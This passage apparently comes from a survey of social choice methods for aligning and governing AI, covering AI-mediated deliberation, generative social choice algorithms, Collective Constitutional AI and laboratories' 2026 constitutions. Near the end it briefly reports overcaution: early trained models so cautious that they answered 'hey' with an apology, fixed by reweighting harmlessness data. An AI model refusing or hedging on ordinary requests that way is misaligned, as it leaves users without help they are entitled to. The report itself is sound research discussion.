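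Habermolt's record suggests that many people would not correct them. Of 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion, only eight had revised one. Opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users were also more alike than those written after an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 began with the same phrase. Participants in a live session would probably pay more attention, because they are present for the vote.

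### Influence on opinions

A mediator that reduces division does so partly by changing people's minds. Sætra worries that people may regard an AI's statements as neutral and examine them less critically. The outside raters did see the machine's statements as less likely to express the writer's own opinion. The essay replies that the experiments found slanted statements did not predict which way groups moved, and it calls for continued monitoring of deployed systems. It also acknowledges that people with a real political stake might misstate their opinions to influence the result, a possibility the experiments did not test.

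*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people, especially those already sceptical of AI, were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would run it. If sceptics stay away, a statement that every participant endorses may still lack the support of the wider population.

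## Writing a set of statements that represents a population

When people disagree about whether abortion should be legal, any statement they all accept has to avoid the question. The Habermas Machine and similar systems still search for the best single statement. Another option is a slate, a small set of statements that each represent part of the population and may contradict one another.

Online consultation platforms such as Polis, which Taiwan has used in national policymaking, already produce similar sets of statements. Participants submit statements and vote on one another's, and the platform highlights a selection. It can only highlight statements that participants wrote. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to search among all possible statements.

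### Two questions for the model

Theorists can prove properties of voting rules but very little about language models, so Fish and colleagues design a procedure that asks the model only two kinds of question. They prove that the procedure produces a representative slate of statements if the model answers perfectly, then measure how well a real model answers.

Let u_i(α) be the rating that person i would give statement α for how fully it captures their view.

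- A discriminative query takes a person and a statement and returns u_i(α).
- A generative query takes a group S and a number r, and returns the statement whose r-th highest rating within S is as high as possible.

If r is the size of the group, the generative query maximizes the lowest rating, as the egalitarian rule does. If r is 1, the statement it produces may suit one person perfectly and nobody else.

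### Balanced justified representation

A slate of k statements for n people satisfies balanced justified representation (BJR) if one can assign each person i a statement ω(i) from the slate, spreading people as evenly as possible over the k statements, so that no group S, statement α and threshold ϑ meet these conditions:

$$|S|\ge\frac{n}{k},\qquad u_i(\alpha)\ge\vartheta\ \text{ and }\ u_i(\omega(i))<\vartheta\ \text{ for every } i\in S.$$

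A group of at least n/k people is large enough to claim one statement. If all its members would rate the same statement α at ϑ or higher, at least one of them must be assigned a statement that they rate at ϑ or higher. The statement α can be any possible statement, including one that nobody has written.

The even spread matters because an older axiom without it, justified representation, lets a slate of three give two statements to a third of the people and one to everybody else. The shared threshold matters because without it, the rule would forbid every case in which n/k people all prefer the same statement missing from the slate. Fish and colleagues show that some populations have no slate that meets this stricter rule. In their example, a slate of three must represent two trios, each with circular preferences. One trio gets at most one statement, and two of its members always agree on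 a better one.

BJR is a modest guarantee. With 100 people and five statements, up to 19 people can all strongly like the same missing statement, and BJR does not require the set to include it.

### The greedy algorithm

Suppose a slate of two statements has to represent six people, so each statement covers three. Only three statements about a town's speed limit are possible: lower it everywhere (P), lower it near schools (M) or leave it unchanged (Q). Each person would rate them from 0 to 6 as follows.

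| | Person 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Third-highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| M | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Q | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 2 |

1. The algorithm asks for the statement with the best third-highest rating, which is P.
2. It assigns P to the three people who rate P highest (1, 2 and 3) and sets them aside.
3. It repeats the question for the other three. Their lowest ratings are 0 for P, 3 for M and 2 for Q, so it adds M and assigns it to them.

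Persons 5 and 6 would much rather have Q, but two people out of six are too few to be entitled to one of the two statements. A slate of M and Q would contain something that everyone rates at 4 or more, but it violates BJR because persons 1, 2 and 3 all rate P at 5 or more and both M and Q below 5. P and Q together also satisfy BJR, so the axiom rules out some slates but still leaves more than one to choose from.

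The algorithm always satisfies BJR. Suppose a group of at least n/k people would all rate some statement α at ϑ or higher, and consider the first round in which the algorithm sets one of them aside. The whole group was still present when that round began, so the generative query could have returned α. The statement it did return was at least as good by the query's measure, so everyone set aside in that round rates it at ϑ or higher. This includes at least one member of the group, as BJR requires.

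### Why the prompts get long

The prompt for the generative query must include information about everyone who is still unassigned, so it grows with the population. Fish and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable without assumptions about people's preferences.

Suppose a prompt can describe only 16 of 100 people, and the slate has five statements. All 100 people like one popular statement, and for every set of 16 people there is a niche statement that only they like. Whichever 16 people the prompt describes, their niche statement is a correct answer because they like it as much as the popular one. A slate of five niche statements reaches at most 80 people. At least 20 people then like nothing on the slate, though they all like the popular statement, so the slate violates BJR. Longer prompts help only slowly. With 10,000 people, five statements and prompts that describe 1,250 people, no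 algorithm can guarantee BJR with fewer than about 10⁷² generative queries.

These populations are contrived, because real opinions don't come with a separate statement for every random set of 16 people. The VC dimension, which also sets the sample size in Qiu's model, measures how close a population comes to having such statements. It is the size of the largest group in which, for every subset, some statement scores above a threshold with everyone in that subset and no one else in the group. If opinions vary along three dimensions and people prefer statements close to their own position, the VC dimension is 4.

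When this dimension, d, is finite, the algorithm can show the generative query a random sample of people. The required sample size grows with k⁴(d + log(k/δ)), where δ is the accepted chance of failure, and doesn't depend on the size of the population. This makes a national consultation possible in principle, but the sample is still large: for five statements, d = 4 and a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the expression gives about 12,000 people, which must be multiplied by a constant that the proof doesn't specify. The algorithm also needs a predicted rating from every unassigned person for each statement it adds.

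### The abortion pilot

In August 2024, Fish and colleagues surveyed 100 US residents, chosen to match the country on gender and on voting in the 2020 presidential election. Participants answered open questions about abortion, summed up their position in three sentences and rated five example statements on a seven-level scale from "very poorly" (0) to "exceptionally" (6).

OpenAI's GPT-4o handled both queries. It predicted a participant's rating from their answers and their ratings of the other examples. It couldn't write a good statement when given only everybody's views and a value of r, because it was bad at finding a subset of people who might agree. It was better at writing for people already known to be similar, so the system used clustering to find several like-minded groups, had GPT-4o write a statement for each, and kept the one with the best predicted ratings.

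The slate contained three statements in favour of legal abortion, one against it in most cases, and one that accepted it in cases such as rape or danger to the mother's life and emphasized education. A new sample of 100 people then rated all five. The researchers assigned 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating people gave their assigned statement.

| Rating of the assigned statement | Slate from the algorithm | Slate from a single GPT-4o prompt |
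|---|---|---|
| "Exceptionally" | 54 | 50 |
| "Excellently" | 30 | 28 |
| Below "well" | 1 | 3 |
| Average (0 to 6) | 5.31 | 5.15 |

For the second slate, GPT-4o read all 100 survey responses and wrote five statements at once. This slate received 78 high ratings, nearly as many as the algorithm's 84. Much of the algorithm's score comes from the topic, on which positions are familiar, and from assigning people to statements after the fact using their own ratings. The researchers ran each method once, so the gap of six people could easily be luck. They also didn't score a slate written without reading the survey or one made up of participants' own statements, so the pilot can't show how much either the survey or the new drafting contributed.

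The three statements in favour of legal abortion were nearly interchangeable, and readers in all groups rated them similarly. Proportionality requires this repetition, since about 60 of the first 100 participants held that view. The repetition shows a reader how common the view is, but it makes the slate less varied. No statement on the slate expressed the position of the about eight participants who favoured a limit after the first trimester.

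Neither slate clearly violated BJR. A violation requires a group of at least 20 people with a shared complaint. When each slate was tested against the other's statements, the largest such group had five people for the algorithm's slate and nine for the other slate.

### A word budget, and room for error

A sequel with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), removes two limitations of the first algorithm. That algorithm fixes the number of statements and ignores their length, and its proof assumes a perfect language model.

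In the new version, the user sets a total length, and each group controls a share of the words equal to its share of the people. If 80 people share 160 words, each controls two, so a 20-word statement needs ten supporters. The algorithm starts with a demanding level of approval and looks for the statement of a certain maximum length that the most people would approve at that level. If the supporters together control enough words for the statement, the algorithm adds it and sets aside only as many supporters as its length requires. Otherwise it tries other lengths and then lowers the approval level. A large group with one view can end up with one long statement or several short ones.

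The guarantee now weakens gradually as the model's errors grow. Suppose predicted ratings are off by at most β, and the model's drafts attract at least a share γ of the supporters that the best possible statement would. A group can then have a valid complaint only if it is at least 1/γ times the usual size and its shared threshold exceeds every member's rating of their assigned statement by more than 2β. The error counts twice because the model can underrate a good statement and overrate a bad one. With β = 1 and γ = 0.8, the group must be at least a quarter larger than usual, and its threshold must exceed every member's rating by more than two points. Boehmer and colleagues also allow for drafts that are less popular or shorter than requested, and prove that no algorithm can reduce the loss from rating errors.

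The guarantee is weak because it depends on β, the largest error, which can be large even when the average error is small. On the abortion survey's scale of 0 to 6, if one prediction is off by three points, the theorem guarantees nothing. The researchers also simulated populations for which they could compute perfect answers and then add errors. With ratings off by up to one point and similarly modest errors in drafting, 45 of 100 slates violated the exact axiom. With errors twice as large, all 100 did. The violations were still much smaller than the theorem's worst case.

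### Tests on reviews and a town consultation

PROSE, the working version of this algorithm, needs only a length limit and some text from each person. Boehmer and colleagues tested it on three sets of 80 online reviews, two for a contraceptive pill and one for a weight-loss drug, and on comments by 41 people in a Polis consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky. They used GPT-4o, with a separate prompt, to rate from 1 to 6 how well each person's assigned statement captured their text.

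| Method | Pill, all ratings equally common | Pill, mostly extreme ratings | Weight-loss drug | Bowling Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROSE | 3.42 | 3.87 | 3.39 | 3.54 |
| Five statements of any length | 3.05 | 3.11 | 3.20 | 2.76 |
| Clustering, one statement per cluster | 3.14 | 3.28 | 3.02 | 2.79 |
| One prompt containing everyone's text | 2.76 | 3.10 | 2.75 | 3.06 |
| One prompt naming only the topic | 2.58 | 2.77 | 3.15 | 2.54 |

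PROSE did best on all four, even though the competing methods had some advantages. The slates of five statements were two or three times the word limit, and the researchers assigned people to the single-prompt slates using the same scores that measured success. For the weight-loss drug, though, a prompt that contained no information about the 80 reviewers scored within a quarter of a point of PROSE.

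Representation was imperfect even by the judge's own scores. The researchers took 100 statements that PROSE had drafted during the process and checked whether each gave some group a valid complaint about the final slate. Between 5% and 19% did for PROSE, compared with 13% to 68% for the other methods.

The slates are also odd to read. One slate about the pill has 14 statements, including two that differ only in whether the side effects "settle down" or "subside" and one that is the single word "Disappointing." According to Boehmer and colleagues, this happens when a long statement narrowly misses the required approval and short ones then win over some of its supporters. By the time the approval level drops, too few supporters are left for the long one to be selected. People who wrote only a sentence or two are easy to satisfy with a fragment.

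### Choosing whom to simulate

PROSE took 31 to 65 minutes per slate. That is fine for a consultation but far too slow for simulation-augmented generation, a 2026 proposal by Milli and colleagues in which chatbots consult simulated people on contentious questions. Kraiczy and colleagues work out how to choose which people to simulate from a larger pool, for example 10 out of 1,000.

One method for choosing ten responses treats each person's likely response as a point in a space where nearby points express similar opinions. If a group is large enough to deserve two of the ten places, and some unchosen response lies within a certain distance of every member, then at least two chosen responses must lie within that distance of somebody in the group. To achieve this, the algorithm gives each person one unit of money and draws a circle around every response. All the circles grow at the same speed.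 When the people inside a circle together have a tenth of the total money, that response gets a place and they pay that amount for it. A large group can pay for several places.

Generating all 1,000 responses to choose ten would be wasteful, so a small model first predicts where each would fall. The algorithm uses these predictions to choose ten, and the large model generates only those.

The pool can be much smaller than the population it represents. Kraiczy and colleagues' formula gives about 16,000 randomly drawn people for a world of 8 billion, if groups need a share three percentage points larger than strict proportionality requires. For the United States alone it gives about 14,000, because the number grows only with the logarithm of the population. The smaller pool requires a looser standard of closeness, in which the chosen responses may be up to four times as far from the group,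 measured as an angle.

Kraiczy and colleagues tested the method on 310 people who had given their views on the 2024 US campus protests, and on users of a Reddit forum where people judge one another's behaviour. For every number of places from three to ten, the method met the standard more often than random choice or ordinary clustering, though less often as the number grew. They judged the results by what the simulated people would have said, so the test would not detect a simulation that misrepresents its person.

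A proportional set of statements can leave out a minority. In one of their examples, about 80% of the simulated people leaned towards letting pension fund managers consider ethics at some cost to returns. With four places, a group needs 25% of the population to be sure of one, and the algorithm chose no dissenter. Clustering and random choice each picked at least one, but failed the proportionality standard because they gave the majority too few places. Someone who asks a chatbot a contested question may well want to hear the strongest dissent. In this example, whether they do depends on the number of places, which the developer sets.

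### Factions within a party

Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, simulates politicians, who leave a longer written record of their views. He built an agent for each Swiss lawmaker from speeches, votes and documents from 2003 to 2023, and tested the agents on 12 legislative projects that went to a popular vote between 2024 and 2026. For each project, a language model drafted four statements meant to represent a whole party. The party's agents criticized and rated the statements, the model revised them, and the process ran for five rounds.

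The measure is the share of a party's factions whose members give the statement an average rating of at least 3.75 out of 5. Each faction counts equally, whatever its size, so the measure is closer to the egalitarian rule than to BJR. The drafted statements often covered more of a party's internal views than its official press releases did, mainly for left and centre-leaning parties.

Press releases are a weak baseline because parties write them to persuade voters and have reasons to hide their divisions. The ratings also come from the same agents whose objections shaped the drafts, and no lawmaker judged whether the statements represented them.

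### Whose views the models predict worst

All these methods depend on guessing how people would rate statements they have never seen. Three tests compare such guesses with real choices.

| What the model knew about each person | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,300 words of survey answers, and ratings of four other statements (Fish and colleagues) | Put two different ratings in the right order | 87% correct |
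| Comments in a town consultation (Boehmer and colleagues) | Score five upvoted statements higher, on average, than five downvoted ones | Right for 84% of people |
| Politics, age, sex, education and location (Gudiño-Rosero) | Predict a choice between two policy proposals | 77% correct for the best of six models |

In the abortion survey, the predictions were off by 0.93 points on average. This was a favourable case, because the model was given each person's ratings of similar statements. Ratings of the two example statements most in favour of legal abortion had a correlation of 0.88, so one strongly predicted the other. The algorithm also has to identify who likes a given statement most, and accuracy on that task was 83%.

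The consultation result is weaker than it looks. Averaging over five statements hides many individual errors, and the test covered only 51 users. Boehmer and colleagues ran it with both of their scoring prompts, the one inside PROSE and the one that judged the slates, and each got 84%. But across users, the gap in scores between upvoted and downvoted statements under one prompt had a correlation of only 0.13 with the gap under the other. The researchers take this as a sign that the judge was independent of the system it judged. It also suggests that neither prompt reliably measures how strong one person's preferences are.

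Errors do more harm when they fall on some groups more than others. Gudiño-Rosero studied 8,719 choices that 267 volunteers made between proposals from the two main candidates in Brazil's 2022 presidential election. After fine-tuning on some of the volunteers' choices, all six models predicted the choices of liberals more accurately than those of conservatives and centrists, and the choices of college-educated people more accurately than those of others. These gaps remained when the training data included equal numbers from each group, so a shortage of conservatives in the survey doesn't explain them. Some differences by sex favored men and others favored women. The models date from 2024 or earlier and the volunteers came from one country, so the size of the gaps in current models and other countries is uncertain.

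A moderate gap in accuracy can become a large gap in representation because a statement needs a minimum number of supporters. Suppose 12 people would all approve a 20-word statement that needs ten supporters. If the model recognizes each person's approval 90% of the time, independently, it counts at least ten supporters 89% of the time. If it recognizes each approval 70% of the time, that falls to 25%. These figures ignore outsiders whom the model counts by mistake. When the count falls short, the group has to settle for a shorter statement or one that fits its views less well. Drafting can also be skewed. In Chooi and colleagues' tests, GPT models wrote poor common-ground statements for simulated conservatives.

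For important decisions, Fish and colleagues propose a final check that uses real votes instead of the model's guesses. Participants would vote on the finished slate and on all the statements they and the other participants wrote. The organizers would adopt the slate only if none of the participants' statements gave a group a valid complaint under BJR. With 100 participants who each wrote one statement, a complete check takes about 10,000 ratings. It can't detect a complaint based on a statement that nobody wrote.

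## Who is consulted, and on which decisions

Fish and colleagues' final check would let participants reject a slate of statements by voting. The organizers would still choose the participants, set the question and decide what to do with the result. Every rule described so far depends on those choices, and the theorems take them as given.

### Four questions before the count

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, by Vincent Conitzer and eleven co-authors, grew out of a workshop in Berkeley in December 2023. They ask who should give input, in what form, about which alternatives, and what rule should combine it.

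Ideally, everyone affected by a system would have a say, though others would have to speak for small children and animals. Since developers can't ask everyone, they could draw a representative sample, as organizers of citizens' assemblies do, or let people elect or appoint delegates. In practice, they mostly hired annotators through crowdwork platforms such as Mechanical Turk.

Input should be easy to give, informative about people's values and usable in training. Free-text comments meet the first two conditions, but the training methods of 2024 couldn't use them directly. Sorting responses alphabetically is easy and usable but reveals nothing about values. Conitzer and his co-authors suggest letting people choose their own format and training a model to convert what they write into ratings.

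The alternatives could be the few responses an annotator sees, all possible responses, sets of responses, or probability distributions over responses. In principle they could be all possible settings of the network's parameters, but people could not compare those.

For the rule, the paper gives an example with 23 voters.

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A-B-C |
| 4 | A-C-B |
| 9 | B-C-A |
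| 4 | C-A-B |
| 2 | C-B-A |

Any of the three can win, depending on the voting rule. The Borda count elects C, with 25 points against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant-runoff voting first drops C, which has the fewest first choices, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. The pairwise majorities form a cycle, and the ranked-pairs method discards the narrowest, A's win over B, so B wins.

### Two ways to add a vote to RLHF

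The first proposal, reinforcement learning from collective human feedback, adds an explicit vote to the usual training. In one version, a jury ranks the responses to each prompt, a voting rule merges the rankings into one, and developers train the reward model on the merged ranking. With the nine people from the earlier example as the jury, Copeland's rule would produce the ranking A-B-C, and the Borda count would produce B-A-C.

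The rule applies only within each jury. When juries disagree about similar prompts, the reward model still has to fit all their rankings at once, and it combines them much as the Borda count would.

In the other version, a model learns to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate a response. Developers then simulate a population and use a welfare function to combine the predicted ratings. If 80% of the annotators are under 40 but only half of the affected population is, the simulated population can correct the imbalance. This method relies on the recorded characteristics to explain people's preferences, which they do only partly, and it requires comparing the strength of different people's ratings.

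The second proposal replaces reinforcement learning with simulated decisions. A simulated population votes on candidate responses, and developers train the language model to imitate the winners. Alternatively, the population votes each time a user asks something, as in Freedman's jury. With 16 candidates and 100 simulated voters, each reply requires 1,600 predicted ratings.

### Collective decisions at every stage

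Both proposals start after the developer has decided to build the system, gathered the data and chosen the architecture. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (May 2026), Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues argue that people should have a say in those decisions too. They match stages of development with voting problems that theorists have already studied.

| Stage | What people would decide | Related voting problem |
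|---|---|---|
| Authorization | Which tests a system must pass before use | Electing a set of tests, and taking the median of proposed thresholds |
| Data | The mix of sources, and what to exclude | Dividing a total among categories |
| Labelling | What to record when annotators disagree | Voting to find a fact, or keeping a distribution of labels |
| Architecture and training settings | Trade-offs such as energy use against capability | Electing one option from a feasible list, or vetoing some |
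| Fine-tuning | Which values the model should follow | Merging rankings, or electing a set of principles |
| Use | Which sources the model consults, and which principles guide it | Dividing a total among categories, and settling principles in advance |

The median suits thresholds, as it suited annotators' feature weights, because one person's extreme demand has little effect on it. Choosing the tests and thresholds together, with guarantees of fairness, is an open problem.

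Architecture is the hardest stage to open to public input. Bachmann and colleagues concede that developers can dismiss public opinion there by citing technical requirements. They suggest letting voters choose only among architectures capable of the task, or veto those they find unacceptable.

They also treat the finished system as a voting rule that takes a prompt and everyone's stated preferences and returns a response. This makes some axioms testable. For example, one can run the system with and without the preferences, and if people prefer the response produced without them, something is wrong with how the system uses their input. Testing only for equal treatment is too weak, because a system that ignores everyone's preferences also treats everyone equally.

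Some unfairness shows up only over time. In one example, a chatbot advises students on where to study, and the stakeholders include eight educational institutions. Leaving one out of a single answer may be reasonable, but leaving it out every time is unfair if it offers suitable courses.

The paper reports no trial, and it leaves open who the stakeholders are and how much weight each should have. Bachmann and colleagues want people to set the weights democratically too, for example through a council advised by experts. But someone must choose that council, which raises the same question of who decides.

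### A constitution from a thousand Americans

Collective Constitutional AI is the best-documented attempt to use public input to train a model (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024). Anthropic ran it in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organization that works on public participation in AI.

1. A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population on age, gender, income and region. Two screening questions admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family.
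2. On Polis, participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements about how a chatbot should behave. The organizers supplied 21 statements to start with. Participants could add their own after casting 30 votes. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
3. The Collective Intelligence Project removed statements that were duplicate, nonsensical, hateful, irrelevant or technically infeasible, which left 275.
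4. A clustering algorithm sorted participants into two groups by their votes, and each statement got a score for its support in both.
5. The team kept the highest-scoring statements, merged similar ones and reworded them as instructions, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". The result was 75 principles.
6. Anthropic trained one model on these principles and another on its own constitution of 58 principles, with everything else the same.

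Step 3 removed three quarters of the statements, mostly before any scoring. Some removals were matters of judgment. For example, the organizers dropped a proposal to keep AI from people with criminal records.

### The scoring rule and its missing guarantees

The score in step 4 is called group-aware consensus. For a statement s, it multiplies the estimated share of each opinion group g that agrees:

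$$\text{GAC}(s)=\prod_{g}P(\text{agree}\mid g,s).$$

Suppose one group has 80% of the participants. If 95% of that group and 60% of the other agree with a statement, its overall support is 88%, but its score is 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57. If 86% of each group agree with a second statement, it has less overall support but a higher score, 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement would become a principle.

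Huang and colleagues chose the score to protect small groups from the majority. It amounts to Nash welfare with equal weight for each group, so, as with Zhong and colleagues' parties, the result depends on how the groups are drawn. Suppose 90% of the first group and 80% of the second accept statement A, while 80% and 95% accept statement B. B scores 0.76 and A scores 0.72. If the algorithm had split the first group into two with identical opinions, A would score 0.65 and B would score 0.61.

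The team worked down the list until it had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. Chance probably affected which statements were included. Even if every vote had gone to the 275 surviving statements, they would have averaged only about 139 votes each. With that many votes and 85% agreement in two equal groups, random variation would typically move a score by about 0.05, while the cut-off was only 0.02 above the median score.

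Bachmann and colleagues point out that the process has no formal guarantees and doesn't use established results from social choice. They would treat writing a constitution as a multi-winner election in which the candidates are values. Rules for such elections can guarantee every large enough group some of the winning values. Under group-aware consensus, a group can block a statement but can't guarantee that one is included. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* lists two conflicting statements that both failed to reach consensus, one putting the common good above individual rights and the other putting personal responsibility and liberty above collective welfare.

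A proportional rule might have included both, and training would then have blended two contradictory principles. Requiring consensus may therefore suit a constitution better than proportionality does. But it also means that the public constitution doesn't address the questions that divide people most, so the model's behaviour on them depends on the rest of its training.

Anthropic merged duplicate ideas so that popular ones wouldn't count several times. It later wrote that it wasn't sure this was the right choice, and that keeping the duplicates might have reflected majority opinion better. The merging was also incomplete, since at least five of the 75 principles are about giving truthful or factual answers. Only one mentions people with disabilities. Training draws principles at random, so truthfulness comes up at least five times as often as disability.

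### How the constitutions and models differed

About half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlap. The public one puts more weight on impartiality and on being easy to understand, and it more often describes good behaviour than forbids bad behaviour. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) prints both. Anthropic's version has four principles about not offending people from non-Western or poorer countries. The public version has none, which is unsurprising because only Americans were consulted. The organizers had included a statement about respecting non-Western perspectives among the first 21.

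The two models performed much alike on the general tests.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo score | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness, Elo score | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

Elo scores come from people choosing between two models' replies, and a model with a 22-point lead wins about 53% of the time. Huang and colleagues call that difference only just significant, while Anthropic reports no significant difference in its post.

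The clearest gain was on a test of social stereotypes, where the public model showed less bias on all nine dimensions, including disability. But even though the model followed the public's principles, its answers to opinion-survey questions were two to three percentage points less like those of Americans across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often.

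The public model was more willing to answer contested questions of fact. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why that was false, and the other model refused to answer. These examples fit the differences between the constitutions, but Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether either model followed its principles. They also used the same training prompts for both models, and some of the public constitution's principles had little bearing on those prompts.

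Participants voted on the principles, but engineers decided how strongly the harmlessness principles as a group counted against helpfulness. The first models were so cautious that they answered "hey" with an apology for earlier harmful responses. Anthropic fixed this by giving the harmlessness data less weight, and wrote that the weighting mattered much more than it had expected.

### Laboratories' documents in 2026

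Anthropic's current constitution, published in January 2026, came from a different process. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists Anthropic staff and several Claude models as authors and thanks outside reviewers. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) counted fifteen names in the list of external contributors, two of them Catholic clergy. According to the Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026), the reviewers also included a California judge and Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor. Zittrain said Anthropic had been open that the document is not a constitution in the sense of "flowing from the governed".

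Anthropic has also consulted dozens of religious scholars. *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them* (2026), a New York Times report published in The Indian Express, describes private meetings at which many guests had to sign nondisclosure agreements. Such consultation can improve a text because experts notice mistakes that a survey would miss. But the people Anthropic invites have no vote, and outsiders can't check what advice it rejected. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the constitution doesn't establish who must approve changes to it.

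Microsoft published its "humanist AI code of conduct" on September 14, 2026. The code requires, among other things, that a Microsoft model let a user turn it off. The Harvard Gazette names several outside reviewers of Anthropic's document but none of Microsoft's, so it is unclear whether Microsoft's had any.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described an aim closer to social choice in 2025, when he said that ChatGPT should reflect the "weighted average, or whatever, of humanity's moral view", according to Fortune's *Tech leaders want to use religion to teach AI right from wrong* (2026). An average needs a common scale for moral views and a weight for each person, and he specified neither in that remark. On a question such as abortion, the average may also be a position that few people hold.

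No released model is publicly known to have been trained with an explicit voting rule. Bachmann and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that developers rarely use social choice mechanisms in RLHF, and they named no exception. The model with the public constitution was an experiment. Any laboratory that keeps only the majority's label is implicitly using a voting rule, and a laboratory could use an explicit one without announcing it.

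### A council chosen by lot

In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) writes that no formal democratic oversight shaped Claude's constitution or its equivalents at other laboratories. He proposes a People's AI Constitution Council of 100 randomly selected Americans. Members would receive three months of briefings and serve for two years.

The council would choose three constitutions from candidates submitted by AI laboratories, research organizations and members of the public who gather 100,000 signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, would test models trained under each candidate. Companies that wanted federal contracts would have to train their models on one of the three, and other companies could ignore them.

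Under this proposal the public's choice has a consequence, which it didn't in Collective Constitutional AI. Frazier calls the proposal a brief sketch, and it doesn't specify a voting rule. If members voted for their three favourite constitutions, a bloc of 51 could choose all three. A proportional rule would let any 34 members who agreed on a constitution secure one of the three places. But each company then picks one of the three, so if every company preferred the 34 members' constitution, a third of the council would in effect set the standard for everyone.

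Control over which constitutions are put to a vote matters as much as the vote. Laboratories can submit constitutions directly, while ordinary citizens need 100,000 signatures. A council that can only choose among the submissions can't improve a poor set.

### Whether votes are the right input

Tan Zhi-Xuan and co-authors argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that AI systems should be aligned with standards that suit their social roles and that the affected people would agree on, rather than with preferences. On this view, a medical assistant should follow the norms of good medical advice even when patients prefer flattery. People's answers are often inconsistent, and Conitzer and his co-authors caution that correcting them assumes that people have "true" values underneath. If they don't, the correction may discard information, and a developer could use it to remove inconvenient feedback.

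This objection is strong against treating clicks between two responses as a record of people's values, but weaker against voting in general, because people also disagree about the standards for a role. Collective Constitutional AI asked participants for rules instead of favourite responses, and still needed a way to choose among 275 rules. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people may agree on a rule, such as that a chatbot should be fair, and disagree about what it requires in a given case.

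Huang and colleagues present their method as one possible route to the widely accepted fair principles that Iason Gabriel called for, because every participant had an equal chance to propose statements and vote. People can accept a fair procedure even when they dislike the result. Group-aware consensus also suits this aim better than a simple majority would, because it rewards statements that both groups can accept. But participants can agree on a principle that is unfair to somebody outside the sample, and people excluded by the screening questions had no vote.

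Some matters arguably shouldn't go to a vote. A majority shouldn't decide whether a chatbot may reveal someone's medical history, and voting can't change whether the moon landing happened. A developer can set limits on these matters in advance and let people vote on the rest. Anthropic's staff, rather than voters, chose the "hard constraints" in its 2026 constitution. Whoever sets the limits can also use them to keep awkward questions off the ballot. Publishing the limits, with reasons, at least lets outsiders contest them.

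### Who keeps control

A formal rule can make a process look more democratic than it is. In Collective Constitutional AI, the organizers chose the population, the platform, the first statements, the moderation criteria, the cut-off and the training method, and nothing required Anthropic to use the result in a product. Huang and colleagues wrote that they did not want to claim to represent the will of the US public, and that their work might draw attention away from how companies are governed.

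Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology, makes a similar complaint about the religious consultations. He told The Indian Express for its article *Why Anthropic is turning to religion to shape Claude's values* that such messaging is partly "rhetoric in the service of their business".

One reply is that without an imperfect consultation there would usually be none at all. Anthropic also published its data, its code and a list of its own judgment calls, so outsiders can criticize the cut-off or recompute the scores with different groups. A company that asks a few advisers in private offers nothing comparable. These are good reasons to run such experiments, but a single experiment doesn't justify describing a model as publicly governed.

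A sponsor could show that its consultation had power by committing in advance to adopt the result or explain any departure from it. It could also measure the effect, as Bachmann and colleagues propose, by comparing the system's behaviour with and without the public's input. Collective Constitutional AI came close to this comparison, since its two models differed only in their constitutions. The measured differences were mostly small, and Anthropic remained free to ignore them.
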